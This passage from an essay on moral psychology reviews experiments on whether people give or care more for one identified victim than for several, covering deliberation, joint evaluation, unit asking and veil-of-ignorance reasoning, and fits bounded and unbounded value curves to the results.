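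The Swedish evidence is weaker. Without deliberation, 78% of people were willing to give something to one child and 65% to eight. With deliberation, the figures were 68% and 71%. The overall test showed no reliable effect of deliberation on the amounts. A simple comparison of 111.4 and 132.5 kronor would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is one of many possible comparisons. The Swedish participants also found the appeal for one child more realistic than the appeal for eight, which could have affected their gifts.

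Even if people who deliberated really did give more for the group than for one child, the difference was small. The Israelis who deliberated gave 1.12 times as much for eight children as for one, and the Swedes gave 1.19 times as much. Leo, the imagined donor with K = 0.5, would value helping the eight 1.16 times as much as helping the one. Deliberation therefore removed a pattern that no rising value curve could explain, but the pattern that remained fits a curve with a very low ceiling.

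One likely reason is that each person saw only one appeal. A student might decide that the number of children matters a great deal and still not know how much to give, because she hasn't considered what she would give for one child. Thinking longer could reduce the influence of sympathy, which was probably strongest for the single child, without giving her an amount per child to multiply.

The experiment also couldn't have detected fully proportional giving, because eight times 46.6 shekels is 373 and the prize was only 100. Some participants may have assumed that treating eight children would cost eight times as much. If so, a shekel does the same good in either appeal, and equal gifts are consistent with valuing each child equally.

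The preference for one child doesn't always appear. When researchers repeated the original experiment with 1,835 Americans and hypothetical gifts of up to $5, people offered about the same for one child as for eight. The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, since many people offered the maximum.

Deliberation can also make people more generous. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Linda Skitka and others in which people decided who should get subsidised treatment for AIDS. Participants who had to do another task at the same time were less willing to help patients they blamed for their illness. Without the distraction, liberals helped these patients as much as other patients, but conservatives still did not. Perhaps thinking increases generosity most in people who already hold a principle that requires them to do more. If so, someone who believes that eight children matter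 eight times as much as one might respond differently from someone who has never considered the question.

### Seeing both options

Kogut and Ritov showed some people both appeals, one for a single child and one for a group. These people gave similar amounts to each, so the preference for the single child disappeared. The preference reversed only when others had to choose one appeal, as they chose the group more often. Seeing both appeals also made people less likely to give, and they gave less on average than people who saw only one.

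In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, Erlandsson (2021) compared these ways of asking in ten studies with more than 9,000 people. Two of the studies compared a project that could treat one identified patient with a project that could treat three unidentified patients. One study was about children with cancer and the other was about adults with COVID-19.

| | Cancer: one identified | Cancer: three unidentified | COVID-19: one identified | COVID-19: three unidentified |
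|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating out of 100, seen alone | 80 | 80 | 56 | 60 |
| Rating out of 100, seen together | 63 | 87 | 49 | 77 |
| Share of the budget, seen together | 31% | 69% | 28% | 72% |
| Share of people choosing the project | 13% | 87% | 13% | 87% |

When each person saw only one project, the two projects got about the same ratings. People who saw both clearly preferred to treat three patients, even though nobody had told them to think harder or taught them about a bias.

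The budget shares are close to the 25% and 75% that would give every patient the same amount. This probably reflects an idea of fair division rather than linear value. If both projects cost the same, a person who wants to do as much good as possible should put the whole budget into the one that treats three people. This is true on the linear, logarithmic and bounded curves, as long as each further patient adds some value. So splitting the money in proportion to the number of patients doesn't show that a person values treating three patients three times as much as treating one.

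Forced choices reveal even less about the strength of a preference. Leo would value treating one patient at 0.865 and three at 0.998, so he would join the 87% who chose the larger group. A large majority can easily form around a weak preference, as another of Erlandsson's studies shows. When people divided money between a project for six women and a project for six men, 63 of 75 split it equally. When others had to choose one project, 78% chose the one for women.

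People sometimes choose to help fewer people even when they see both options. In one study, 46% chose to treat four out of four patients instead of six out of 100. In another, 70% chose to treat one relative instead of three strangers. Most people would probably defend choosing the relative on reflection, because they think they owe more to their families. Choosing four patients over six is harder to defend, since treating six of the 100 doesn't make the other 94 worse off.

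Joint evaluation can reveal something about strength when people put an amount on each option. In work by Christopher Hsee and colleagues that Erlandsson describes, people who saw one appeal were willing to give no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100. Those who saw both were willing to give almost twice as much for the 200. If "almost twice" means 1.9 times, the bounded curve fits with K at about 950, and so does the unbounded curve n^0.93. But on the bounded curve, no number of bears could be worth more than 10 times as much as 100 bears, while on the unbounded curve 20,000 bears would be worth about 135 times as much. Comparing 100 bears with 200 can rule out a ceiling of a few dozen bears, but it can't show whether there is a higher one.

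### Asking about one person first

Hsee and his colleagues also developed a method called unit asking. Before a donor decides how much to give to a group, she says how much she would give to one of its members. The idea is that she will then want her gift to the group to be consistent with that answer.

In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) asked Americans to imagine an appeal to buy Christmas presents for 20 kindergarten children from poor families. In the first study, people who had considered one child beforehand offered an average of $90 for the whole group, compared with $47 from those who had not. Asking people to consider one child first, called unit asking, also raised offers in three later studies, one of which used an appeal for children with cancer. All the gifts were hypothetical.

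The last study, with 1,979 people, also varied the size of the kindergarten.

| Average offer | 20 children | 200 children |
|---|---|---|
| Asked only about the whole group | $38.94 | $74.98 |
| Asked about one or five children first | $62.92 | $203.67 |

When the number of children rose from 20 to 200, the average offer rose 3.2-fold with unit asking and 1.9-fold without it, though the smaller rise could have been chance. Moche and colleagues describe the pattern with unit asking as close to a straight line, but the offer per child fell from $3.15 to $1.02. If offers had risen in proportion to the number of children, the average for 200 children would have been $629.

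The two average offers with unit asking fit both a bounded curve with K at about 56 and the unbounded curve n^0.51. For 2,000 children, the bounded curve predicts an offer of about $210 and the unbounded curve about $660, so testing a third group size could have helped to tell them apart. Even then, limited budgets could have made the offers level off. The averages are also uncertain because a few people offered very large sums.

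Offers also depended on how many children people considered first. People who first considered one child offered an average of $93 for the whole group, while those who first considered five offered an average of $174. Someone with a settled view of what a present for each child is worth would give the same total either way. The difference suggests that some people based their offer on their previous answer rather than on a value they already held.

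Unit asking can also backfire. In *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2023), people imagined working for an aid organisation and rated projects treating a parasitic disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In one study, some people rated a project for one child in one village before rating a project for 20 children in another village. They gave the larger project an average of 76 out of 100, while people who saw only the larger project gave it 82. The researchers suggest that people who rated both projects may have felt they had already done their part, or that the first project had used up some of the budget.

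In the next study, unit asking raised the rating of the larger project from 82 to 87 when the single child was one of the 20. Moche and colleagues count this as greater sensitivity to numbers. But the same people rated helping that one child at 80, 7 points below helping all 20. When the single child lived in another village, people rated helping the child at 64 and helping the group at 80, a difference of 16 points. Unit asking within one project made people keener to help the group, but the gap between one child and 20 was smaller than when the child lived elsewhere. A scale that stops at 100 also leaves little room for a larger group to score much higher.

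Results from other researchers are mixed. Branden Johnson and Adam Finkel found a clear effect when they asked how much the United States should spend to prolong one American's life and then 100 lives. In 2023, Maier, Lucius Caviola and others found no consistent improvement in sensitivity to numbers.

### Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman gave people a way of reasoning about numbers instead of a general instruction to think. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), they reported seven experiments with 6,261 people. Participants first considered what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then responded to an ordinary version of the same problem.

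Someone who is equally likely to be any of six people would want the decision-maker to save five of them rather than one, as in Barnett's island example. After reasoning this way, participants were more likely to favour the greater good in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a policy question about self-driving cars. They were also more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities. Further tests suggested that the effect did not come simply from repeating an earlier answer, thinking about probabilities or taking another person's perspective.

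These results are better evidence of reflection than a change in gifts after an arithmetic exercise, because participants had considered a reason they could accept or reject. But that reason already assumes that everyone's survival matters equally, and a follower of Taurek could again reply that the case changes once people know which group they are in. A participant who later favours the five may have accepted the veil as a fair test, or may have followed the reasoning without asking whether the test was fair.

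It is also hard to use the veil to measure how much more a larger rescue is worth. Participants who care only about their own survival should choose whichever plan saves more people on average, as in Harsanyi's argument about the rescue. Their answers would look linear in the number of lives saved even if, as outside observers, they placed a ceiling on the value of lives.

### Short instructions and considered preferences

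Some instructions raise the amounts people offer or give, and others lower them. In another study by Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 1,500 people answered the kindergarten appeal without unit asking. Those who first rated their feelings offered $60 on average, while those who rated them afterwards offered $46. Asking about one child also usually raised offers, but asking for rational considerations lowered the Israeli students' gifts to a single child. A researcher who calls one of these responses the considered one needs a reason to trust that instruction over the others.

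The instruction to rely only on rational considerations is especially hard to interpret. A student might take it to mean ignoring her sympathy for the child, and so give less. But sympathy isn't a factual error, and neither Brandt's nor Railton's account of full information simply requires her to set it aside. She might give more again after learning what the treatment involves. Similarly, someone who has just rated the importance of the number of children knows that the researchers are interested in it, and may give it more weight than she would after longer, less directed thought.

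People who see two projects together get useful information without being told which considerations are rational. Their preference for treating three patients over one is therefore some evidence of what they would endorse on reflection. But a side-by-side display also highlights whatever differs between the projects, and the participants made their choices in short online studies. They did not hear arguments about aggregation or learn what their choices would imply for much larger groups. Nora and Leo would both choose to treat the three patients but could still disagree about whether 2,000 lives are worth twice as much as 1,000.
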